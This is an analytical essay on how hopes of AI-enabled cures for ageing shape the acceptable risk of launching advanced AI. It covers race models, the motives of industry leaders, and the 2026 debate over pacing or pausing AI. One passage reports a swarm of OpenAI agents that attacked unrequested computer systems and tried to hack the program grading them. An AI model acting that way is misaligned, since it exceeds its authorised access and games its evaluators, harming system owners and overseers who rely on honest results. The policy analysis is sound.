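Bostrom argues that poor people have reason to want an earlier launch, but in his model this holds mainly for those who discount the future. Suppose two people each have 40 years left and a discount rate of 3%. If a successful launch would make the first person's life longer but no better, that person should accept a risk of up to 15%. If it would make the second person's life both longer and ten times as good, that person should accept up to 32%. Without discounting, both limits would be about 19%, because 1,400 extra years matter far more than a few bad years of waiting.

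Poor people also tend to die sooner. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average remaining years of life is much smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom says it doesn't disappear.

Love for relatives brings the risks that older and younger people would accept closer together. Suppose a grandmother has 9 years left, her grandson has 55, and each cares about the other as much as about themselves. By the constant-rate formula, they should both accept a risk of up to 38%. If each cared only about themselves, she would accept 51% and he would accept 14%. The shared limit is closer to her figure because she is in danger of dying soon.

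### A race to build the first AI

All of this applies even without a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the effect of competition, with n teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

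Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care which of them succeeds, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any of them is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s · e. But it also makes a disaster more likely by ε if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

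s · e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e · n)

If this gives a number above 1, teams choose complete safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Number of teams | e = 1 | e = 0.75 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 73% | 60% |

Disaster becomes more likely as enmity rises or more teams join. It becomes less likely as μ rises, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, better information makes things worse. With two teams and e at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and also if both know each other's. A team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has a strong reason to skimp on safety. (Extra teams can make the race safer if each knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, because the weak teams that take the biggest risks are then unlikely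 to win.)

### What changes when survival is part of the prize

A cure that everyone can use should make this race safer. Let V be the value of being first and L the value to each team of living much longer. The winner gets V + L, and if the cure is shared, the losers get L. Dividing by V + L to fit the model's scale gives

e = V / (V + L)

If the cure is worth as much as winning, e falls from 1 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster with two teams falls from 50% to zero. If the losing team has only a 50% chance of getting the cure, e is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 33%. A credible promise to share the cure could therefore make a race much less dangerous, even if nobody slowed down.

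*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two states that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe a catastrophe has to be for a joint pause to suit both states. Two of the paper's seven authors, including Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, but the logic doesn't depend on the institute's campaign.

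Personal survival has another effect that neither model includes, because neither treats delay as a loss. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, however long that took. A team leader with nine years left to live might not wait that long, and under the timing formula would launch at a 51% risk even without competitors. The prospect of a shared cure gives people less reason to cut corners to beat their rivals, but more reason to cut them to finish before they die.

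Sharing the gains from AI may not be enough to prevent excessive risk when rivals are close. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, adds a race between two teams to Jones's model of wealth and extinction. In one example, the loser still gets 70% of the winner's consumption. A single planner would run the AI until humanity's chance of survival fell to 67%, but when the gap between the teams is small, the leader continues until it falls to 25%. If the leader were about twice as far ahead, it could stop where the planner would. The thesis doesn't include longer lives, which would give both teams more to lose.

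Fear of death may do little to restrain a race. In the two-player model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), both players lose the same amount if ruin occurs, so the loss cancels out when each decides whether to move first. A developer who thinks a rival's AI would be just as deadly gains no safety by letting the rival win. The benefit of a cure for ageing that everyone would share cancels out in the same way.

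### Why selfish people accept more risk than a planner would

Damon Binder's model shows how large the gap between private and shared interests can be. In it, people should wait until the risk of launching falls to

m / (m + r)

where m is the yearly chance that some other danger destroys what they care about. This is Bostrom's formula with no deaths after a successful launch. A planner who cares only about humanity's survival would set m at the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI. Binder takes 0.1% as an example, and the planner should then wait until the risk from AI is about 1%. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war would launch at about 9%. A person with nine years left would launch at 51%.

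Some of that difference comes from counting future generations, but a planner acting only for people now alive would still be more careful than an old ruler acting for himself. With actual death rates, the planner would wait until the risk fell to about 6%, while a selfish 80-year-old would launch at 30%. If the launch went wrong, most of the people who died would be much younger than him.

Binder warns that better safety techniques can tempt people to launch. Suppose launching today carries a 12% risk, and somebody publishes a technique that halves it. The government in the example would have waited at 12% but launches at 6%, although a planner would have waited until the risk was 1%. The technique is still valuable, but the government has used some of the added safety to launch earlier.

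AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* argues that people who risk humanity for private gain will take more risk than is best for society. In one of its examples, somebody hires an AI lawyer for $100 instead of a human one for $10,000, despite believing that such systems are gradually taking power from humanity. One customer adds little to the danger but saves $9,900. People could accept the risk for the same reason if they expected AI to extend their lives, which would be a much larger reward.

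### Whether AI's leaders are racing for their own lives

Several of the people who fund or run AI companies want to live longer. Fortune (2016) reported that Larry Ellison of Oracle had called mortality "incomprehensible", that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin hoped to "cure death", and that the investor Peter Thiel wanted to live to 120. Altman takes the diabetes drug metformin and fasts for 15 hours a day, according to BBC Science Focus' *Why billionaires could reverse ageing for everyone*. He has funded Retro Biosciences, and in 2018 he put down a deposit with Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains so that their contents could one day be uploaded to computers. Amy Dockser Marcus writes in The Information that Jeff Bezos reportedly helped to finance Altos Labs, a life-extension company with $3 billion.

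This is good evidence that they want longer lives, but weak evidence that they want AI for that reason. They also spend little on longevity by the AI industry's standards. Outlook Business' *Living Forever* cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that found the ultra-wealthy had spent more than $5 billion on longevity in 25 years. Anthropic raised about sixteen times as much in a single share sale. BBC Science Focus complains that billionaires don't fund the most promising research on ageing, which would be surprising if they were desperate to live longer. But someone who expected AI to solve ageing might sensibly fund AI instead.

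The ages of Altman (41), Amodei (43) and Hassabis (50) count against the idea that self-preservation explains the race. If safety work removed 10% of the risk each year, a purely selfish American of 40 would wait until the risk fell to 1.4%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). People of their age who agreed with him and cared only about living longer should want to slow down. But the three might disagree with him, or think that waiting achieves little. If safety work removed only 1% of the risk each year, the 40-year-old would stop waiting at 12%. They may also want to save other people, which these figures don't take into account.

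An anonymous LessWrong post, *Saying the quiet part out loud* (2023), shows that the motive exists. Its writer wanted AGI to arrive at "the last possible moment so that I and my close ones do not die". The writer had never met anyone else who admitted to this view, and suspected that many people kept it secret because it sounded selfish. That may be true, but their silence is poor evidence, since people who don't hold the view would be silent too. One reader replied that with AGI probably so close, people would do more for their own survival by making it safer than by making it faster. For Americans up to the age of about 60, that is right if waiting a year lowers the extinction risk by at least one percentage point.

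Other explanations for the race are at least as plausible. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money, though he can only be guessing. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how a researcher who sees the danger might stay at OpenAI because the work pays extremely well and someone else would build the AI anyway, but they think people overdo this kind of explanation. Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* that some military and security leaders ask in private "how do we get this first?" rather than how to avoid the risks. He gives no source, but it would be surprising if nobody in their position asked that.

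A better test of motive is whether developers would stop if their rivals did. Someone who needed a cure soon would keep going. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing. "I think so," he replied, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). In July he proposed that American laboratories coordinate a slowdown if a standards body found major risks in new models, Semafor reported. In his September essay, Amodei also asked the whole industry to slow down. These positions are what we would expect from people afraid of losing a race, and they don't suggest that either man is hurrying to save his own life.

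But a chief executive risks little by agreeing to a pause that is unlikely to happen. The New York legislator Alex Bores told his followers in September that technology companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts against compulsory audits. The companies' response to an actual agreement would be much better evidence of their motives.

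Heads of government have more to gain from speed because they are older. On 3 September 2025, before a military parade in Beijing, a live microphone picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both then 72, talking about long life. Xi said people used to live until 70 but "these days at 70 you are still ...", in To Vima's translation. Putin replied that continual organ transplants might let people grow younger and perhaps even become immortal. Xi also said that people could soon live to 150, according to Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025).

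Neither man mentioned AI in the reported remarks, and their exchange was small talk between two ageing men about their health, not a statement of policy. But it does show that the idea of radically longer life has reached people who could block an agreement to slow AI down. Donald Trump, who could also block one, is 80. Still, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that the United States couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause".

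## How the promise of cures is used in the dispute over slowing AI

People on both sides of the public dispute over slowing AI cite the promise of cures. Some use it to argue against any delay and others only against a permanent ban, while Amodei cites it in essays where he asks his own industry to slow down.

### Andreessen's charge of murder

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the most extreme version of this argument in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented had it not been held back "a form of murder", as TechRadar quotes him. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) treated the passage as an argument against any pause that cost lives. Andreessen had influence in Washington at the time. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority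 leader, listened to him and was due to host him a week later as a star guest at a forum on AI.

Andreessen's examples in the passage are car crashes, pandemics and soldiers killed by their own side, which have little to do with ageing. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, roughly 2% of all deaths. Even if AI could prevent all of them, a year's delay would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it lowered extinction risk by 0.015 percentage points. That is a fiftieth of the reduction needed if AI could prevent all deaths. Self-driving cars also don't need superintelligence, so a pause on the most capable general models need not delay them. To oppose every slowdown on the grounds that people would die as a result, Andreessen needs to promise far greater medical benefits than he does there.

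Calling delay murder also discourages people from asking how many lives it might save. If a year's delay leads to 62 million deaths, those deaths should be compared with the number it might prevent. But few people think murder is acceptable whenever it saves more lives than it takes, so someone who accepts the label may never make the comparison. The label is wrong because a murderer means to kill, and a legislator who votes for safety tests doesn't mean to kill cancer patients. It would also apply to routine investment decisions, such as a venture capitalist's choice to back a photo-sharing app instead of a drug company, since these leave some deaths unprevented too.

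### Wanting both the cure and the delay

Although she has a personal stake in a cure for cancer, computer science professor Emma Pierson argued in The Atlantic in 2026 that AI should slow down. By the reasoning in Andreessen's manifesto, such a delay could lead to her death, and he was among those who responded to her.

Her position is consistent. A patient with a 3% chance of dying within a year gains from a year's delay if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about three percentage points. A smaller reduction is enough if the patient also cares about healthy relatives, who lose less by waiting. A slowdown might also delay a cancer cure by less than its own length if work with specialised tools continued.

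People who want AI developed quickly often speak on behalf of the sick, and Pierson's essay shows that people who need a cure don't all want the same thing. But she is only one person, and as a computer science professor, she has probably thought more about the dangers of AI than most patients have.

### Amodei asks for a slower pace

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei predicts cures and tells the story of his father's death, then asks AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

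Amodei gives two reasons for asking now. The first is that AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thinks this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet.

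His plan has three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them, with about the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm that they did.

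Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable. If that delayed the end of natural death by the same amount, then by the simple count of deaths, 62 to 124 million people would die who would otherwise have lived. To break even, the delay would have to lower extinction risk by 0.76 to 1.5 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, a two-year delay would be worthwhile if it removed about 15% of that risk. Amodei thinks the time could "greatly reduce" the risk that something goes seriously wrong, which would easily be enough. But his own father missed a cure by a few years, not much longer than the delay he wants, and that delay would make other people's fathers miss one too.

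Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 because he didn't see what researchers would do with the time. Studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI, he writes, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI and pause afterwards depends on safety research becoming much more productive once AGI exists. If Amodei is right, part of that improvement has already arrived, so there is less reason to hurry towards AGI to get it.

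### Rivals agree and the White House refuses

According to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026), Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and Musk agreed as well. Hassabis had said in January that he thought he would support a pause if every other large company joined. Many of their employees wanted something similar. In July, 1,134 AI laboratory employees had signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace development.

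Donald Trump rejected the idea two days after the essay came out. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted it to stay ahead, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that guardrails were possible but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". Stanciuc adds that Trump had dismissed fears of extinction a few days before.

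Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary doesn't need the promise of cures to reject a slowdown, since even a small benefit would outweigh a risk of zero. Trump's disagreement with Amodei was about the danger and China. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) likewise put the rivalry with China at the centre of the dispute.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had asked for help in slowing AI development together. On 29 September, Trump instead got them to sign a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and Trump described it as morally binding. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

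Some critics thought Amodei was the wrong person to ask for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A leading company can benefit from a rule that slows everyone down, because its rivals have less chance to overtake it, and Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not require developers to give up "commercial advantage". This doesn't make the rule a bad one, but it is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to write it.

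### The November sequel

At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gave the medical promise a larger part in his account of his career. He began as a biologist looking for better treatments for diseases, including some that had affected him and his family. He moved into AI in 2014 because he believed it would be the most effective way to speed up that work.

He also writes that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, it has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, which would mean giving up those benefits.

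Amodei objects to treating the decision as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because people's actions affect the risk. Bostrom begins with a choice of this kind, between launching now at a fixed risk and never launching. If care can lower the risk, greater benefits are a reason to take more care, since a disaster would destroy the cures too.

The sequel proposes a law with five parts: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. The speed limit would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a version of this limit. It will wait 14 days, and it has delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh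 (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

The length of the wait limits how many times a year AI can improve itself, however fast it works in between. A 90-day wait allows at most about four rounds a year, and a 60-day wait about six. A 14-day wait allows up to 26, so Anthropic's own limit will matter only if the rounds become very fast.

If a six-week delay at Anthropic postponed the end of natural death by six weeks, about 7 million more people would die, by the simple count. Under Andreessen's principle, the delay the company has announced would then be mass murder. By the same count, the delay would have to lower extinction risk by about 0.09 percentage points to be justified. Both figures assume that Anthropic would otherwise have developed the cures first and that no rival is close behind. If a rival is two weeks behind, the cures would arrive at most two weeks late, and the other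 four weeks of delay would add little safety unless the rival waited too.

### Bostrom's case against a bad pause

Bostrom gave an interview in November to a16z, the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded. His 2026 paper offers opponents of a slowdown a far more careful argument than the manifesto did, but gives them only limited support. He often favours a pause of months or a few years once AGI exists, and he would not call such a pause murder. He objects to pauses that come at the wrong time or in the wrong form, and lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire.

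Several objections concern credibility. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would help. If people call for a pause, nobody listens and no disaster follows, the next warning may be harder to believe. The record so far doesn't fit this second worry very well. In 2023 an open letter asked for a six-month pause. The industry ignored it and no catastrophe followed, yet three years later the heads of several leading companies were asking for a slowdown themselves.

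He also worries that developers might move to countries with weaker rules or carry on in secret. An exemption for national security could shift AI from civilian companies to the armed forces, which would have less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. If several countries agreed to stop, each would have a reason to cheat and to suspect the others of cheating.

A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in AI capability when it ends. If people stop training large models but keep improving chips and algorithms, the accumulated progress arrives all at once. Suppose these improvements together make a given amount of spending three times as effective each year. After a two-year pause, developers could train models with nine times the effective computing power for the same money, and society would have had no experience with anything in between. After a long enough pause, dangerous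 models might run on ordinary home computers, where no government could control them. Limits on chips and algorithms would reduce this problem but require much more intrusive enforcement.

The rest of the list is mostly political. Badly written rules could burden companies with paperwork without making anything safer. A recession could make people more hostile to each other, and enforcement could require a surveillance state. Campaigning for a pause might radicalise some supporters or lead AI companies to unite defensively and play down the risks. Trump's remark about negative forces suggests that calls to slow down provoke opposition, though in this case the calls came from the companies.

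Bostrom gives no probabilities for the dangers of a pause, and they can't all be large at once. A pause loose enough to let work continue elsewhere is unlikely to produce a global police state, and one strict enough to do so would probably stop most of the secret work. His list is therefore most useful for choosing between kinds of pause. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research as a compromise.

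### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom compares three.

| Kind of pause | What ends it | Main attraction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading developer slows down alone | A competitor catches up | Needs no new authority and can't last long | Too short if the lead is small |
| One government imposes a moratorium | That government changes its mind | Can last long enough for serious safety work | Work moves abroad or to the military |
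| Countries agree on a prohibition | The parties agree to lift it | Leaves fewer places to carry on | Becomes permanent, or needs oppressive enforcement |

Bostrom finds the first relatively attractive. Its weakness is that leads are now only a few months long, although a competitor who saw strong evidence of danger might also agree to wait. He thinks officials could more easily lift a government moratorium they had imposed for practical reasons than one demanded by a mass movement that had taught people to regard superintelligence as evil. A rule that allows AGI once it meets a safety standard might in theory be better than a ban, but he doubts that anyone could write the standard precisely enough.

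He is more hopeful about small international agreements. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, neither could safely stop alone, but both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

Anthropic's six-week delay belongs in the first row. Amodei's second step falls somewhere between the first two rows, since companies would coordinate with government help, and his third resembles the small agreement between powers. Yudkowsky and Soares want the measure in the last row, with no end date. The objection that delay causes deaths is much stronger against some of these proposals than others. A fixed six-month suspension would lead to at most 31 million deaths by the simple count, and would have to lower extinction risk by 0.38 percentage points to offset those deaths. A prohibition that outlasts everyone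 now alive would deny them all the cures. Someone concerned only with the medical promise could therefore accept the suspension but oppose the prohibition.

### Whether a pause could become permanent

The writer wolajacy fears that a pause now would end the project for good, while Katja Grace expects people to return to anything so valuable. Wolajacy's worry matters even if a pause would eventually end. Suppose a government plans a six-month pause, with a 10% chance that it lasts 20 years. The average length is then about two and a half years, and the fall in extinction risk needed to justify the pause rises from 0.38 to 1.9 percentage points. Most of the expected deaths from the delay come from the small chance of overrunning, so anyone designing a pause should work hard to ensure that it ends.

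Bostrom describes one way a pause could last longer than planned without anyone wanting it to. Governments might postpone the launch each time the date arrived, like a swimmer who has decided to go into cold water but stands at the edge and keeps thinking "not yet". He thinks competition, which also makes a pause hard to start, would probably prevent this, so the danger is greatest when one developer or one international body has complete control.

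If people believe that AI will bring medical cures, a slowdown is also less likely to become permanent. AIDS treatment offers an encouraging precedent. In October 1988, activists, many of them dying, surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs. By 1992 the agency had rules that let it approve drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit. But those patients could name the drugs they wanted, while people who might benefit from a cure that a future AI invents have nothing so definite to demand, and many don't know that they might benefit.

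Bans on human cloning are a less encouraging precedent, because they have lasted for decades with little sign of ending. But few people's lives depend on cloning, so these bans are weaker evidence of how long a ban would last if many people needed what it forbade.

Grace has long thought that people in AI give up on slowing down too easily. Matuschak's notes on her earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, summarise her complaint that people ambitious enough to try to build something close to a god treat building it more slowly as impossible and not even worth trying. The fear that a slowdown would become permanent involves a similar double standard, because people who expect AI to reorganise the whole economy sometimes assume that no one could write an expiry date into a law and keep to it.

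### Being able to hold back

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in 2025, argues that the ability to hold back AI development is worth having whether or not anyone uses it soon. He calls it "capability restraint" and treats it as one of three things that safety depends on, along with making AI systems safer and judging accurately how dangerous they are. Without the ability to stop, a developer could do little with an accurate warning.

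A simple example shows how useful the ability to delay a launch could be, even if only people now alive count. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive with a 2% or a 60% chance of killing everyone, and tests can show which. Developers who can't delay will launch in either case, so the average risk is 31%. Developers who can delay will launch the safer system at once but spend ten years making the dangerous one safer. If they remove 10% of the remaining risk each year, its risk falls from 60% to about 21%. About 8% of people now alive die during the wait, so in the dangerous case a person's chance of dying before or at the launch is about 27%. Averaged over both cases, that chance is about 15%, roughly half the 31% risk when developers can't delay.

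Old people don't share in this gain. Almost 60% of Americans aged 80 would die during the ten years, and with the remaining risk at launch, their chance of dying in the dangerous case would be about 67% instead of 60%. The tests would also have to be much better than any that exist now. If they were useless, the ability to stop would help much less, because nobody would know when to use it.

Carlsmith's point addresses part of Bostrom's list. Many of the worst outcomes happen when governments improvise a pause in a crisis, without inspectors, an agreed standard for resuming or trust between rivals. Governments could put all three in place while AI development continued, so few lives would be lost to delay. Placing outside evaluators in companies is a small start, and Bostrom's inspectors in data centres would be a much bigger step. But the means to stop AI could also be misused, so Bostrom's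 warning about surveillance applies to these preparations too.

### Whether the promise has changed a decision

The promise of cures has clearly changed what people say about slowing AI, but it is much harder to find a decision about the pace of AI that would have been different without that promise.

| Decision | Main reasons given | Part played by cures |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei moves into AI, 2014 | Faster biomedical research | The main reason, by his own account |
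| Trump rejects a slowdown, September 2026 | Lead over China; dangers "won't happen" | None in his reported remarks |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026 | Risk from self-improving AI | Did not prevent the delay |
| Amodei rejects a full pause, November 2026 | Authoritarian rivals; benefits; belief that AI can be safe | One reason among several |

China is the reason officials give most readily. In the second part of the same commentary, Parekh calls China and open-source AI the "fault line" beneath the argument over Amodei's proposals, with Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on opposite sides. The China argument also leaves more room for delay than the medical one. A country nine months ahead can slow down by several months and still be ahead, and Amodei relies on this when he says that pacing need not mean losing the United States' lead. But people die of old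 age during every month of delay, whichever country is ahead.

AI companies have commercial reasons to move fast, even when nobody offers them as a justification. Karpf reports that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Basu describes a leaked prospectus in which the company set out a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But investors may be putting less pressure on companies than these figures suggest, at least over small delays. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its six-week delay. Altman said in September that OpenAI would postpone its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions".

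The promise of cures could still have influenced people who never mention it. Schumer listened to Andreessen, and a legislator who has heard delay called murder might quietly drop a bill. Evidence of this would be a vote, memo or testimony in which someone gave lost cures as the reason for opposing a particular limit. The public arguments of 2026 include opinions of that kind, but no decision made for that reason.

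Export controls on advanced chips show how people weigh the promise of cures against the rivalry with China, because the promise is a reason to oppose the controls and the rivalry is a reason to support them. The controls slow down Chinese laboratories that might otherwise help to find cures, and Bostrom lists them among the policies that would probably delay AI a little. If saving lives through faster AI came first, supporters of the controls would at least have to explain why the deaths caused by this delay are acceptable. Amodei, who went into AI to cure disease, wants the United States to keep the controls.
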